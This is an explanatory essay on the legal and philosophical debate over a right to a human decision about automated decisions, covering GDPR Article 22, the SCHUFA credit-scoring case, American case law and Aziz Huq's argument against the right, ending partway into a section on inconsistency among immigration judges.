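# The case against a legal right to a human decision

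## What is a legal right to a human decision, and who has one?

A legal right to a human decision entitles a person to have a human either make an important decision about them or review it with the power to change it. Lawmakers have aimed the right at automated decisions, which a computer system makes with no human judgment on the particular person's case. These include decisions about who gets a loan, a job interview or a welfare payment. Europe has had some version of the right since 1978, and the United States has parts of one.

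The case that did most to define the right is *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), decided by the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), the EU's highest court. A lender refused a loan to a woman, called OQ in the court papers, after SCHUFA, a private German credit agency, gave it negative information about her. SCHUFA scores a person by grouping them with people who have similar characteristics and using that group's behavior to calculate the probability that the person will, for example, repay a loan. OQ asked SCHUFA what data it held on her and asked it to erase some that she said was incorrect. SCHUFA told her the score and the broad method but withheld the factors and their weights as a trade secret. It added that its customers made the actual decisions, although the lender that relied on the score probably could not explain it.

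*The right to human decision* (2026), a survey of proposals for such a right, distinguishes three forms. With human review, OQ could contest the refusal before a person who has the final say. With an opt-out, she could choose to have a person handle her application from the start. A bar would prohibit machines from making a whole class of decisions, whatever the people affected would prefer. For a bank or a welfare office, review takes up staff time only when someone complains, an opt-out requires a human process alongside the automated one, and a bar means the system cannot decide at all.

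The same survey lists the African Union, Canada, China, the EU, the United Arab Emirates, the United States and Uruguay as endorsers of the right, along with governments that rule over most of the world's population. Many of these endorsements are in AI ethics guidelines, and a person who is refused a loan cannot sue under a guideline. *The Case for a New Right to a Human Decision* (Shany, 2023) therefore treats it as a candidate for a new international human right, which still needs the moral argument and political support that earlier candidates had to gather.

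### Article 22 and its ancestors

The earliest forerunner of this right is a French statute of January 1978 on computing, data files and civil liberties. Its Article 2 forbade courts to base any assessment of a person's conduct on automated processing that described their profile or personality, and a second clause dealt with administrative decisions. Article 15 of the EU's 1995 data protection directive (95/46) required member states to give people a right not to be subject to significant decisions based solely on automated processing meant to evaluate "certain personal aspects". Countries implemented this differently. Italy, for instance, banned purely automated decisions in court proceedings but gave people only a right to object to those made by private firms.

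Neither law seems to have changed much. Aziz Huq, a law professor at the University of Chicago, traces this history in *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), the article central to most of the later debate. He finds a single German ruling on the 1995 right, which held that the right did not cover credit scoring. He also finds little evidence of why the drafters wanted Article 15.

The current version is Article 22 of *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). The GDPR has applied since May 2018 to companies and many public bodies, but not to criminal and security investigations.

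Under paragraph 1, a person has the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects on them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The right therefore applies only if there is a decision, no human had a real part in it, and its consequences are serious. The GDPR's preamble gives two examples, the automatic refusal of an online credit application and recruitment by software without any human intervention.

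Paragraph 2 narrows this considerably. It allows automated decisions where they are necessary for a contract between the person and the organization, where EU or national law authorizes them and lays down safeguards, or where the person has given explicit consent. For the contract and consent exceptions, paragraph 3 requires the organization to at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. A law that authorizes automated decisions must itself provide the safeguards, and the CJEU has held that these include the same three entitlements. Paragraph 4 bars automated decisions from using especially sensitive data, such as data on health, ethnic origin or religion, unless the person explicitly consents or a law serving a substantial public interest allows it.

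The article therefore contains two of the three forms. It bars decisions made by machine alone unless an exception applies, in which case a person has only a right to contest the result before a human. For years it was unclear whether paragraph 1 worked as a bar at all. In 2020, Huq read it on its face as an opt-out that a person would have to invoke. The Court has since held that paragraph 1 is a prohibition in principle, which an organization can breach even if no one has objected.

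### When a score counts as a decision

That holding came in OQ's case. After the data protection commissioner of the German state of Hesse rejected her complaint, she went to the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which asked the Court of Justice whether producing a credit score could itself be an automated decision. According to Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023), the case was the Court's first chance to interpret Article 22.

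The Court read the first condition, a "decision", broadly, as covering any act that may affect a person in many ways, including the result of a creditworthiness calculation. Nobody disputed the second, that SCHUFA's calculation was automated profiling. On the third, serious effects, the Wiesbaden court had found that banks refuse a consumer's loan application in almost all cases when the score is insufficient. The Court concluded that producing the score is itself the decision when the lender "draws strongly" on it.

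The Court supported this reading by arguing that the alternative would leave a loophole. If only the bank's refusal counted as the decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain to OQ the logic behind her score, and the bank could not explain it because it generally does not have the information. Under the Court's reading, scoring of this kind is unlawful unless one of the exceptions in paragraph 2 applies. The Wiesbaden judges seriously doubted that German law provided one, because the German statute regulates how scores are used, not how they are produced.

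The ruling is limited because it depends on how much weight the lender gives the score. A bank whose staff review the rest of the file, and sometimes lend to people with poor scores, is in a different position from one whose staff simply follow the score.

### The American pieces

The United States has no general equivalent of Article 22. The closest court ruling is *State v. Loomis*, which the Wisconsin Supreme Court decided in 2016. The trial judge who sentenced Eric Loomis had seen a risk score from COMPAS, a commercial program that estimates the likelihood of reoffending. Loomis argued that this violated due process, the procedural fairness the state owes a person before taking away liberty, property or a benefit. He objected that he could not inspect how the program worked and that it drew on data about groups instead of about him.

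Loomis lost. By Huq's account, the court reasoned that the program used only public data and answers Loomis had supplied, so he had a chance to deny or explain them. But the court warned that a judge who consults a score may not make it the "determinative factor" in deciding whether an offender can be supervised safely in the community. Huq takes this to rule out fully automating bail decisions too, although the case was about a sentence.

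Huq finds two further possible bases for the right in the US Constitution. The Sixth Amendment guarantees a jury in criminal trials, and if a judge cannot replace the jurors, it is hard to see how a computer could. Due process usually involves some kind of hearing, and the word "hearing" suggests that a person listens or reads. By 2020 nobody had brought a direct challenge on either ground, perhaps because the tools in use still advised human officials and did not formally replace them.

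The White House made the most explicit American statement of such a right in 2022, in its *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*. The Blueprint says people should be able to opt out of automated systems in favor of a human "where appropriate", a qualifier Cary Coglianese highlights in *A Right to a Better Decision* (The Regulatory Review, 2024). The document was not legally binding, and the administration that published it left office in January 2025.

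State privacy laws in Virginia and Colorado let consumers opt out of profiling used in decisions on matters such as housing, insurance and health care, but both exempt financial institutions covered by federal privacy law, so OQ would have gained little from them. Colorado's separate AI act of 2024 provided for an appeal to a human reviewer where technically feasible, but in 2025 the legislature postponed its start. California's privacy regulator has adopted a rule that lets people opt out of automated decisions on loans, housing, jobs, education and health care, and businesses must comply from January 2027. A business can avoid offering the opt-out if it offers an appeal to a human with authority to overturn the result, so it can choose which of the first two forms of the right to provide.

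### What is in force in December 2026

Article 22 still applies in the EU as originally adopted, but the European Commission proposed loosening it in its Digital Omnibus of 19 November 2025 (European Parliament, *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal*). The proposal would rewrite the article as a list of circumstances in which automated decisions are allowed. It would also specify that such a decision can be "necessary" for a contract even when a human could have made it. EDRi (2026), a European network of digital-rights groups, objected that the proposal moves the article away from a prohibition with limited exceptions.

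The member states seem to have had doubts as well. In *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), published in March, EDRi welcomed a compromise text that appeared to drop the change. The text came from the Council, where national governments negotiate. The Council settled its position on 21 October, as it announced in *Digital rulebook* (2026). Article 22 does not appear among the GDPR amendments listed in the Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules* (2026) or in Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026), a law firm's summary from November. None of this is final, because negotiations begin only once the Parliament has agreed its own position, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026).

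Britain kept the GDPR after leaving the EU, but its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaces Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D. The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 (Commencement No. 6) Regulations 2026* (2026) brought the new articles into force on 5 February 2026 and left earlier decisions under the old rule. Lewis Silkin's *UK data reform becomes reality* (2026) describes the new articles as allowing automated decisions with safeguards, except where sensitive data is involved.

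Under the British text of *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council*, a lender no longer has to fit an automated refusal into one of three exceptions. It must tell the applicant about the decision and let her make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. Britain has thus kept the right to review but dropped the bar on automated decisions, except for those using sensitive data. Whether it gave up anything of value depends a good deal on how well review works (see "Does human review remove errors or add them?").

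The EU's AI Act of 2024, often mentioned alongside Article 22, requires human oversight of "high-risk" systems, a category that includes credit scoring and eligibility for public benefits. Makers must design these systems so that a person can monitor them, disregard their output or stop them, and organizations using them must assign the oversight to competent staff. This is a different kind of rule from Article 22 because it places duties on makers and users but does not entitle OQ to have anyone look at her file. The high-risk duties were originally due in August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed, as part of a package, to postpone them to as late as December 2027 for uses like these, and the EU adopted the AI part of the package on 29 June 2026.

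### What makes a decision human

All these laws depend on telling a human decision from a machine's. Huq thinks this is harder than it looks, because people contribute to automated decisions too. Engineers choose the type of model and, for a neural network, the number of layers and how to connect them. People select, clean and label the training data, which often records what other people did, such as whom the police arrested. Once the system is running, staff correct its output and maintain the machines. If any human contribution were enough, every automated decision would already count as a human one, and the right would have no effect.

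Huq resolves this by looking at when the human judgment takes place. People built SCHUFA's model before OQ applied for her loan, and they knew nothing about her. No one considered her case after the system had placed her in a category. A right to a human decision therefore has to mean either human judgment at that point or not using the machine at all. Huq compares this to a familiar distinction among legal norms. The right requires the kind of judgment a court makes when it applies a duty to drive with reasonable care, because the court settles what the duty means after looking at what a particular driver did. A speed limit, by contrast, is set before anyone drives.

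This definition helps the argument against the right. If humans are involved either way, the right's defenders have to explain why involvement at the later moment is worth more than careful design at the earlier one. Otherwise, Huq suggests, the right comes down to "something like an aesthetic preference". Defenders can reply that only someone who sees the case can consider a fact the designers never thought of, and the next section assesses that reply. Huq was describing the machine learning of 2020 and allowed that human involvement in design might one day fade. The definition would still hold, since it does not depend on who built the system.

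Timing cannot be the whole test, though. The bank employee who turns down almost everyone with a low score also acts after the machine, yet the Court of Justice treated the score as the decision. This is why regulators use the word "meaningful" when they try to define how much human involvement is enough. Under EU guidance on Article 22, a reviewer should consider other factors before making the final decision. Under the new British articles, the test is whether there was "meaningful human involvement", which depends partly on how far profiling produced the result. Ministers can specify by regulation what counts as meaningful involvement. Huq points out that the GDPR leaves open whether a reviewer must reconsider the merits or only check that the procedure ran properly.

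The line is even harder to draw when a person and a machine both contribute to a decision. Suppose a benefits officer reads a language model's summary of a case, accepts the outcome it suggests after changing one detail, and signs the letter it drafted. She saw the case and had the power to decide otherwise, but most of what she knew about it came from the model. *The right to human decision* lists this blurring as one of the practical problems governments would have to solve before putting the right into effect, and predicts that hybrid decision-makers will make it worse.

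### The dispute and its vocabulary

Much of the argument is about mistakes, which come in several kinds. If OQ would have repaid her loan, refusing her was a wrongful denial, because she should have received it. A wrongful grant gives someone a thing they should not have received, such as a benefit they do not qualify for. When a system searches for a feature, such as fraud or a coming default, a false positive is someone flagged who does not have it, and a false negative is someone missed who does. Across many decisions, bias is error that leans in one direction on average, for instance against one ethnic group. Noise is unwanted variation between like cases, as when two loan officers reach different answers on the same file, or one officer reaches different answers on different days.

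A risk score is calibrated if about 30% of the people given a risk of 30% go on to default, and so on for other levels of risk. A calibrated score can still be wrong about OQ, who will either repay or not. A human overrides the system by departing from its recommendation or decision, which may correct a mistake or introduce one. People can look for mistakes by checking decisions one at a time or through systemic oversight, which means testing and correcting the decision system as a whole. For example, they could audit a year of refusals for a pattern that no single applicant could see.

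People defend the right on several grounds: that humans catch errors machines miss, that someone should hear a person before they lose something important, that people are owed reasons, that being sorted by a machine offends their dignity, and that automation gives too much power to whoever runs it. The case against the right, which Huq, Coglianese and Orly Lobel of the University of San Diego have argued in different versions, has two parts. The first is that none of these grounds involves an interest that only a human decision can protect; a duty to test systems, a right to submit evidence or a rule against discrimination would protect it as well or better (see "What could the law guarantee instead?"). The second is that human decisions can themselves be inaccurate, inconsistent and slow, and sometimes harm dignity too, since it can be humiliating to have a stranger go through one's failings.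 Huq limits the claim to decisions that the state makes in large numbers, with plenty of past data and something measurable to predict. These include decisions about welfare, bail and some hiring, but not most trials or any question that depends on moral judgment.

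## Does the right protect an interest that other rights leave unprotected?

Huq argues by elimination. He lists the interests that a right to a human decision might protect, examines them one at a time, and finds that none of them justifies the right in general. Set out as premises and a conclusion, the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. The law should create a general right to a human decision only if some important interest calls for one.
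2. The possible interests are accuracy across the whole population; the affected person's interest in taking part and offering reasons; the demands that the state act on reasons and treat people as individuals; and the wider effects of automation, especially on power.
3. In each case, the law does not protect that interest in similar situations, or an automated decision can serve it just as well, or some other measure would serve it better.
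4. Therefore none of these interests justifies a general right to a human decision.

Huq assumes that something serious is at stake, such as a benefit or a person's freedom. He uses existing law as a rough guide to how much weight people give an interest, but accepts that the law may be wrong. He doesn't settle any question by appealing to "dignity" or "autonomy" alone, because the words have too many meanings. A 2011 survey he cites found US Supreme Court justices using "dignity" in five senses.

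Questions about accuracy (see "Do automated decisions contain fewer errors?") and the chance to give a reviewer new facts (see "Does human review remove errors or add them?") depend mostly on evidence, while questions about the other interests depend more on argument.

### Taking part for its own sake

A person who loses a case may still care that somebody listened. The legal scholar Jerry Mashaw wrote in 1981 that people need to explain and justify their actions, and that taking away the chance to do so denies their self-worth. In 1998 the legal theorist T.R.S. Allan went further, arguing that people who take part in legal proceedings exercise their moral responsibility as equal citizens, and that the law's moral claim to their allegiance rests on their doing so. On either view, the lender could have wronged OQ even if her credit score was right and any banker would have refused her too.

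Huq replies that the law seldom protects this kind of bare participation. The best example he can find is the Sixth Amendment, which lets criminal defendants choose their own lawyer or represent themselves, even if they do no better by representing themselves. Most defendants use a lawyer, who speaks for them. Huq concludes that the amendment protects a person's choice of who will act for them. Even defendants who represent themselves must argue within the court's formal procedures. Outside the courtroom, legislatures and agencies change millions of people's rights without hearing from each of them.

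This reading fits the right to choose a lawyer better than the right to represent oneself. In *Faretta v. California* (1975), the Supreme Court held that the Sixth Amendment gives the accused "personally" the right to make a defense. The law probably wouldn't let people defend themselves badly unless it mattered who speaks for the defense.

Huq could reply more convincingly that taking part in a decision is separate from having a human make it. An automated lender could ask OQ for a statement and take it into account, while a human loan officer could refuse her without contacting her. Examples from the criminal courts show at most that people have a right to speak. A defender of the right to a human decision must also show that speaking only counts if a person is listening.

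One possible reason for the right is comfort. Huq doubts that a human reviewer offers much comfort, since other software may explain a complex model's output better than a person can. That leaves the wish for someone to talk to, which he suspects will fade as people get used to machines. He also mentions research by the psychologist Tom Tyler and others that found people obey the law more after an official has given them a hearing, though other researchers have recently challenged that evidence.

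Another reason to want a human decision is the hope of mercy. Huq answers that mercy is discretionary, so nobody has a right to it. That seems hasty, because a prisoner with no right to a pardon can still have a right to apply for one, and an application is worth little if whoever receives it has no power to make an exception. Still, an agency could meet this need with a hardship office that hears pleas after the automated decision, without having a human make or redo the decision itself.

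Allan's claim that a state is legitimate only when it involves people personally in what it does to them is harder to answer. Examples from existing law cannot refute it, because existing law might be illegitimate. Huq admits in a footnote that he may not have a complete answer. He has no full theory of legitimacy, and says only that he does not find the claim compelling as a general matter.

So Huq has set this interest aside without eliminating it. Allan's claim does need narrowing, since no state could personally involve every driver a speed camera catches. A defender could limit it to decisions with serious consequences, as Article 22 of the GDPR does. The defender would also have to explain why software that considers a person's statement does not involve her. Perhaps only another citizen can treat her as an equal, but this is a claim about dignity and faces the difficulties discussed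 in "Can an automated decision respect a person's dignity better than a human one?"

### Reasons for official acts

American police may not stop someone in the street on a "mere hunch". The rule reflects an old idea in English and American law that the state should have reasons for what it does to people. The legal philosopher Frederick Schauer described giving reasons as a way to show respect and open a conversation. Having to give reasons also slows officials down, which a libertarian will count as a benefit. A score seems to offer none of this. OQ learned her score, but no one had thought about whether to refuse her in particular.

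Huq points out that the state routinely acts without giving reasons. The Supreme Court turns down appeals without explanation, trial judges overrule objections with a single word, and legislatures pass statutes that contain no adequate justification. He argues that the modern state could not perform its basic tasks if it had to give reasons for every official act.

These examples show that the demand for reasons has limits, but not that it disappears for the decisions in dispute. When the Supreme Court declines an appeal, it usually leaves in place a judgment that another court has explained. European administrative law is also more demanding than Huq's American examples suggest. Galetta and Hofmann (2023) point out in *Evolving AI-based automation* that requirements of legality and accountability still apply when European administrations automate their decisions.

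Huq therefore considers a narrower demand, covering only certain coercive acts and decisions about welfare. He says the reasons for these decisions exist, but the designers supplied them earlier, when they built the system for some purpose. Because the code fixes those reasons in advance, they apply to everyone alike, and an official cannot easily invent new ones afterwards to use against a person he dislikes.

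How far a human reason supports each automated decision depends on the kind of system. Suppose a program refuses housing benefit to anyone whose savings exceed a limit. The lawmakers' reason for the limit is also the reason for each refusal. A machine-learning model is different, because training on past cases determines how much each factor counts. Its designers can say why they included the number of credit cards an applicant holds, but nobody judged that four cards and a recent change of address should lead to a refusal. The designers have a reason to trust the model overall, which is weaker than a reason to refuse a particular applicant.

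Reasons settled at the design stage are also no use to a person who, like OQ, never learns them. But a duty to disclose them would solve that problem directly, and a bank clerk can also make a decision without giving reasons. The interest in reasons therefore supports a right to an explanation. It supports a right to a human decision only if human decisions come with better explanations than automated ones (see "Are human decisions easier to explain than automated ones?").

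### Being treated as an individual

OQ's score depended on how other people had behaved, and she could fairly object that the lender should judge her on her own conduct. Courts have sometimes taken this view of evidence. In *Smith v. Rapid Transit* (1945), a Massachusetts court refused to hold a defendant liable on "mathematical chances" alone. Kant's principle that no one may treat a person merely as a means also supports the objection, as does the view that people should not suffer for traits they did not choose.

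Huq first answers that people generalize too. A loan officer who distrusts applicants with many past jobs is also reasoning from a group. Applying one general rule to everyone can even be fairer, as with a military draft. Machines also do not have to rely on group statistics alone, since a designer can give a system any relevant and reasonably available information about a person.

Huq then strengthens the objection by supposing that the human has evidence about the individual and the machine has only statistics. Even then, he sees no problem when the decision is a prediction. States already require seat belts and vaccinations because of evidence about whole populations, so he asks why they could not decide bail the same way. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because a seat-belt law imposes the same small burden on everyone, whereas a judge who denies bail locks up one person, partly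 because of what other people did.

Decisions about the past are different, and Huq explains why with the example of a laptop whose screensaver is blue nine-tenths of the time. The laptop's owner, who is out of the room, believes the screen is blue now because it usually is. A friend walks past, sees a blue screen and believes the same thing.

If the friend has poor eyesight and gets colors right only nine times in ten, her belief is about as reliable as the owner's, but the two beliefs still differ. If the screen had been red, the friend would probably have noticed, while the owner would still have believed it was blue. And if the screen turns out not to have been blue, the owner was just unlucky, but the friend's mistake needs an explanation. The philosopher Martin Smith says that the friend's evidence gives her belief "normic support", meaning that it would be abnormal, and not just unlucky,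 for the belief to be false. David Enoch, Levi Spectre and Talia Fisher make the related point that her evidence is sensitive to the truth.

This matters when the state punishes people. Suppose a benefits office knows that 90% of claimants with a certain pattern of earnings have lied about their income, and it fines all of them. An honest claimant with that pattern pays the same fine as a liar, so the fine does not encourage honesty. If an official checks her payslips instead, the fine depends on whether she lied, and she has a reason to tell the truth.

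Huq accepts this point but thinks it gives the right little support. He says deterrence is the state's interest, not the individual's. Governments mostly use machine learning to make predictions, not to establish past facts. The argument also depends on the assumption that humans look at individual evidence and machines do not, which is probably false.

Huq's first reply doesn't address the complaint an honest claimant would make, that nothing she did could have spared her the fine. That complaint is her own, whatever the state wants to deter. He comes close to conceding this when he notes that blame may also require evidence of the sensitive kind, and that machines may be unsuited to assigning blame.

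His second reply has at least one important exception. According to *When a machine does you wrong, what should you do*, Huq's later restatement of his position in Psyche, Michigan's unemployment agency ran a system called MiDAS that tagged 40,195 claims as fraudulent between 2013 and 2015, and about 85% of those tags were wrong. The system used a predictive tool, but a finding of fraud concerns what someone did, and Michigan law attached large penalties to it.

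The last reply is the strongest. A program that compares a claimant's declared income with her employer's payroll records uses evidence about her, while an official who fines her because she seems like someone who would cheat does not. The screensaver example therefore supports a rule against punishing anyone on statistics alone, which would apply equally to people and machines.

In *The Right to be an Exception to a Data-Driven Rule* (2022), the MIT computer scientists Sarah Cen and Manish Raghavan restate the complaint about individual treatment, starting from how engineers build models. Common training methods minimize the average error over many cases, and the usual measures of accuracy are averages too. A model can therefore do very well overall and still be wrong about a particular applicant. She might have a rare condition that hardly appears in the data, or live in a country where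 the patterns differ. The model might be too simple to capture her case, or might lack the fact that sets her apart. The designers cannot identify all such people beforehand, because if they could, they would correct the model.

Cen and Raghavan agree that people also rely on averages, but they worry that a program can repeat the same mistake everywhere. Suppose each recruiter wrongly rejects a good applicant one time in five. If such an applicant applies to five employers whose recruiters make unrelated mistakes, the chance that all five reject her is about 3 in 10,000. If all five use the same program, with the same error rate, the chance is 1 in 5. The difference will be smaller wherever recruiters share a prejudice, but Huq's remark that people generalize too does not address the risk of repeated mistakes.

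Under Cen and Raghavan's remedy, a decision-maker must check carefully whether a person is an exception to a data-driven rule before applying it, and the greater the possible harm, the more care is due. If the harm would be serious, the decision-maker should presume that the person is an exception until fairly confident that she is not. The person does not have to prove that the model made a mistake. Cen and Raghavan cite *Woodson v. North Carolina* (1976), in which the Supreme Court required courts to consider the individual offender's character and record, and the circumstances of the offense, before imposing a death sentence.

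This is a good reply to Huq, but it supports a duty of care more than a right to a human decision. A lender could meet part of that duty by having its system report how uncertain each score is and not acting on the uncertain ones. Competition authorities could discourage a whole industry from relying on one model. A human is most useful when the model lacks a crucial fact, because the uncertainty it reports may not reflect the gap. Even then, some omissions can be fixed more simply. For example, a university whose admissions program ignores work experience can start asking applicants about it.

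### The power of whoever runs the system

Automation makes official power cheaper to use, and a right to a human decision would limit that use. An agency will penalize fewer people if each penalty takes an hour of staff time than if a program does the work for nothing. Huq's example is armed drones, where keeping a human role might stop a rapid growth in killing. He also worries that the gains from machine learning will go to governments and large firms, which have the data and the computers, and so widen their advantage over everyone else. In Michigan, for example, the agency's revenue rose from $3 million to $69 million after the state introduced MiDAS, according to Psyche.

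Huq also sees some value in leaving discretion to the officials who apply a law. A programmer has to specify a machine-learning tool's goal completely, whereas a law that people apply can stay a little vague and change with the times. Officials' discretion also limits lawmakers' control over the outcome.

Huq grants all of this but still denies that an individual right is the answer. The people affected are scattered and often vulnerable to pressure from the body that runs the system. Americans have had extensive rights in criminal procedure for half a century, but the state has largely found other ways to get what it wants. Privacy rights based on consent have done little better, because people will accept a small reward now for a lasting loss of privacy. Huq would prefer to break up concentrations of power directly, or to redistribute what automation gains. A political system can also allow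 for second thoughts elsewhere, without involving a human in every decision. In his view, these concerns lend the right only "collateral support".

The argument works against rights that individuals have to invoke, including human review and the opt-out. But the Court of Justice now reads Article 22 as a bar on automated decisions, and the argument is weaker against a bar because a regulator can enforce one without waiting for thousands of people to organize. OQ's case is also evidence against the argument, since one applicant's complaint cast doubt on the legality of SCHUFA's scoring in general.

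A bar on automated decisions, though, slows an agency that wants to pay benefits faster just as much as one that wants to impose more fines. If penalties are the worry, a legislature can require staff to approve them and leave payments automated. The concern about power is a good reason to require human decisions in some places, but it does not show that everyone has a right to one wherever the stakes are high.

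### Do existing human rights already cover the harms?

Two human rights lawyers, Elena Abrusci and Richard Mackenzie-Gray Scott, reach a similar conclusion by a different argument. In *AI*, an article for a general audience, they argue that data protection, anti-discrimination and human rights law already protect people from the harms of automated decisions. For example, Amazon developed a hiring algorithm that scored women below equally qualified men. Discrimination law forbids this whether a person or a program does the scoring.

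Verfassungsblog's *Automated Decision-Making and the Challenge of Implementing Existing Laws* (2023) argues that what is missing is enforcement. It adds that a new right would take years to negotiate and that lawyers would then argue for years about its meaning, as they still do about privacy. By then the technology might have changed. The paper favours putting the effort instead into assessing systems before use and into public bodies that can supervise them. In *AI and the Public Sector* (2026), a policy paper for the British campaign group Open Rights Group, Mackenzie-Gray Scott adds that members of the public should not carry the burden of spotting and challenging bad systems, which is close to Huq's view of scattered claimants.

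Their argument supports the case against the right less than it first appears to. In Europe, the data protection law they rely on includes Article 22, so existing law covers the harms partly because it already contains a right to a human decision. They oppose adding a further human right, which is compatible with keeping Article 22. They also want the law to require human supervision of automated systems and a process for complaints. The argument is weaker in places with less data protection, including much of the United States.

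Yuval Shany, a professor of international law at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, disagrees that existing rights are enough. *How far can you go?* (Shany, 2025) examines whether courts could find the right to a human decision in human rights treaties already in force. The right to privacy is the one usually proposed as its source. In OQ's case, Advocate General Priit Pikamäe, an adviser to the Court, linked her claim to the rights to private life and data protection in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, but the Court's judgment did not mention the Charter.

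Shany thinks the link to privacy is weak. Replacing a loan officer with a program does not, in itself, intrude further into the applicant's private life. He argues that her loss mainly concerns dignity, participation, fairness and transparency. Courts have already stretched privacy to cover air pollution, forced evictions and personal reputation. The further they stretch it, the less guidance it provides, and governments may object that judges are writing new law. He concludes that existing treaties could reasonably cover some aspects of the right to a human decision but not the broader claim to fair and transparent algorithms.

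The fullest case for a separate right is in Shany's earlier work, *From digital rights to international human rights*. He writes that campaigners for new human rights have usually offered a moral claim, an analysis of the problem the right would solve, and evidence of broad political support. He finds the first two in the case for a right to a human decision. The moral claims include objections to arbitrary power, discrimination, lack of accountability and the exclusion of the person affected. Political support is patchier. An African Union treaty containing a version of the right entered into force in June 2023. A Council of Europe convention with another version had 31 ratifications by December 2023, seven short of the number it needed to enter into force. Shany admits that lawmakers who propose the right seldom claim broad international support for it.

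None of this fully answers Huq. Shany calls his three criteria mostly descriptive, since they record how people have justified new human rights in the past. If a proposal meets them, that is evidence that states may come to recognize the right, but it does not show that they should. Huq objects that the moral claims on such lists fail under close examination, and the number of treaties that repeat them does not change that.

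Shany has since conceded two points to the other side in *The Need for and Feasibility of an International AI Bill* (2025). He finds that human rights enforcement centered on individual victims is largely ineffective against AI systems because their harms are dispersed and hard to see. He also expects that people may claim a right to services from AI systems that outperform humans, for instance in health care. A patient who made that claim would want the opposite of what a right to a human decision guarantees.

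### What elimination can prove

Huq argues by elimination, so his argument succeeds only if his list of possible interests is complete. He tried to consider the widest range of theories he could, but others have since proposed interests that do not fit neatly under his headings.

Shany suggests one such interest in *A Right to a Human-to-Human Interaction*. Whoever has the power to decide another person's fate stands above that person in some sense, so if a machine makes the decision, some people may conclude that society ranks machines above them. This objection would apply even to a perfectly accurate system that explained itself and considered everything the person said. It is open to doubt, because a traffic light directs drivers without anyone thinking that it outranks them, since people can see that the authority belongs to the government that installed it. A system that assesses someone's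 honesty or prospects may feel more like a superior than a traffic light does, but Shany grants that some people would rather have the machine decide.

A second candidate is autonomy. Noema's *The Right To Be Free From Automation* bases such a right partly on autonomy, in the sense of people's ability to make decisions for themselves. As it stands, this is too vague to test. Whether a person or a machine assesses a loan application, the bank makes the decision, not the applicant.

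Cen and Raghavan's point about repeated exceptions is a more serious addition to Huq's list of interests. A measure of accuracy across the population counts a hundred mistakes about one person the same as one mistake about each of a hundred people. Most people would think the first much worse, because it could shut someone out of work altogether. Huq discusses errors that fall more heavily on one race or sex, and treats them as a problem of equality. But a person whom every employer's software rejects may not belong to a group that suffers more errors. The interest in avoiding repeated mistakes about the same person is real and missing from Huq's list, although using a variety of models might protect it as well as using a variety of people would.

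Step 4 is also open to question, because Huq tests each interest separately, and several interests that are each too weak to justify the right might still justify it together. Suppose that guaranteeing a human decision imposes a burden of 10 units on some common scale of value, and that it serves four interests worth 3 units each. No single interest would outweigh the burden, but the four together would. Defenders often argue this way. Shany lists several moral claims, and Celeste and De Gregorio, in *Digital Humanism*, read the GDPR's rules on automated decisions as protecting a series of constitutional values at once.

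Trial by jury is a useful comparison. Its supporters say that jurors find facts well, that jury service lets citizens take part in government, and that juries check the power of judges and prosecutors. A jury might be worth having because it serves all three purposes to some degree, even if, as a critic might argue, trained judges would be better at finding facts, elections at participation, and appeals courts at checking power.

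How much these interests together support the right depends on why each failed on its own. If Huq has shown that an interest has no weight, adding it to the others changes nothing. But much of his argument shows only that another measure would serve an interest better, and that interest still counts for something until a legislature adopts the measure. He also concedes, with the phrase "collateral support", that concerns about power count for something. He therefore needs to assess the combined weight of the interests, which he does not do.

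He could answer that if human decision-makers make more mistakes and show more prejudice than the systems they replace, accuracy and equality count against the right and could outweigh modest gains in participation. The jury is also a special case, because courts hold few jury trials compared with the millions of benefit claims and loan applications that agencies and banks process. Even a small loss of accuracy in those decisions would harm a great many people.

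## How biased and inconsistent are human decision-makers?

Whether human decisions would be less accurate depends on the people making them. A right to a human decision would have given OQ whichever loan officer picked up her file, with that officer's habits, prejudices and workload. It could not have guaranteed that the officer would be patient and fair-minded. The case against the right therefore starts with how officials and judges decide.

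In *Algorithm v. Algorithm*, Coglianese and Lai (2022) point out that governments already run on algorithms, if an algorithm is any series of steps that leads to a result. Officials' brains follow processes, and agencies and courts follow procedures. Human organizations can also be complex, opaque and prone to bias, the faults that critics find in software. Coglianese and Lai conclude that a government should ask whether people or software would do a given task better, since even imperfect software may do better than people.

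Coglianese's *A Framework for Governmental Use of Machine Learning* lists the faults in human decision-making at length. People can keep only about four variables in working memory at once. They get tired, lean toward the first number they hear and look for evidence that confirms what they already think. Much of his evidence comes from surgeons, pilots and laboratory volunteers, so it shows what mistakes a benefits officer could make but not how often benefits officers make them.

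In The Regulatory Review's *Digital Versus Human Algorithms*, Coglianese and Lai write that an agency using software needs a precise goal and up-to-date data, and must check that the software improves on current practice. Solove and Matsumi (2024), in *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, think that people who favor machines because of human failings are still far too optimistic about decisions on human lives. They argue that machines decide in a fundamentally different way, so human failings do not show that a machine would do the same job better. They are right that a careless official is no evidence for any particular program, but defenders of a right to a human decision must still compare real software with real officials rather than ideal ones.

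### Asylum judges in the same building

Some of the best evidence of inconsistency comes from American immigration courts, where a judge decides whether a person who fears persecution at home may stay. *Refugee Roulette* (Ramji-Nogales, Schoenholtz and Schrag, 2007) analyzes 140,000 decisions by 225 of these judges. Within each court, clerks assign nearly all cases at random, so over many cases every judge should get a similar mix of strong and weak claims. *Asylum Outcome Increasingly Depends on Judge Assigned*, by TRAC, a nonprofit that publishes court data, compares this random assignment to a drug trial in which patients receive different treatments by chance. If grant rates within a court still differ widely, the judges are the likely cause.

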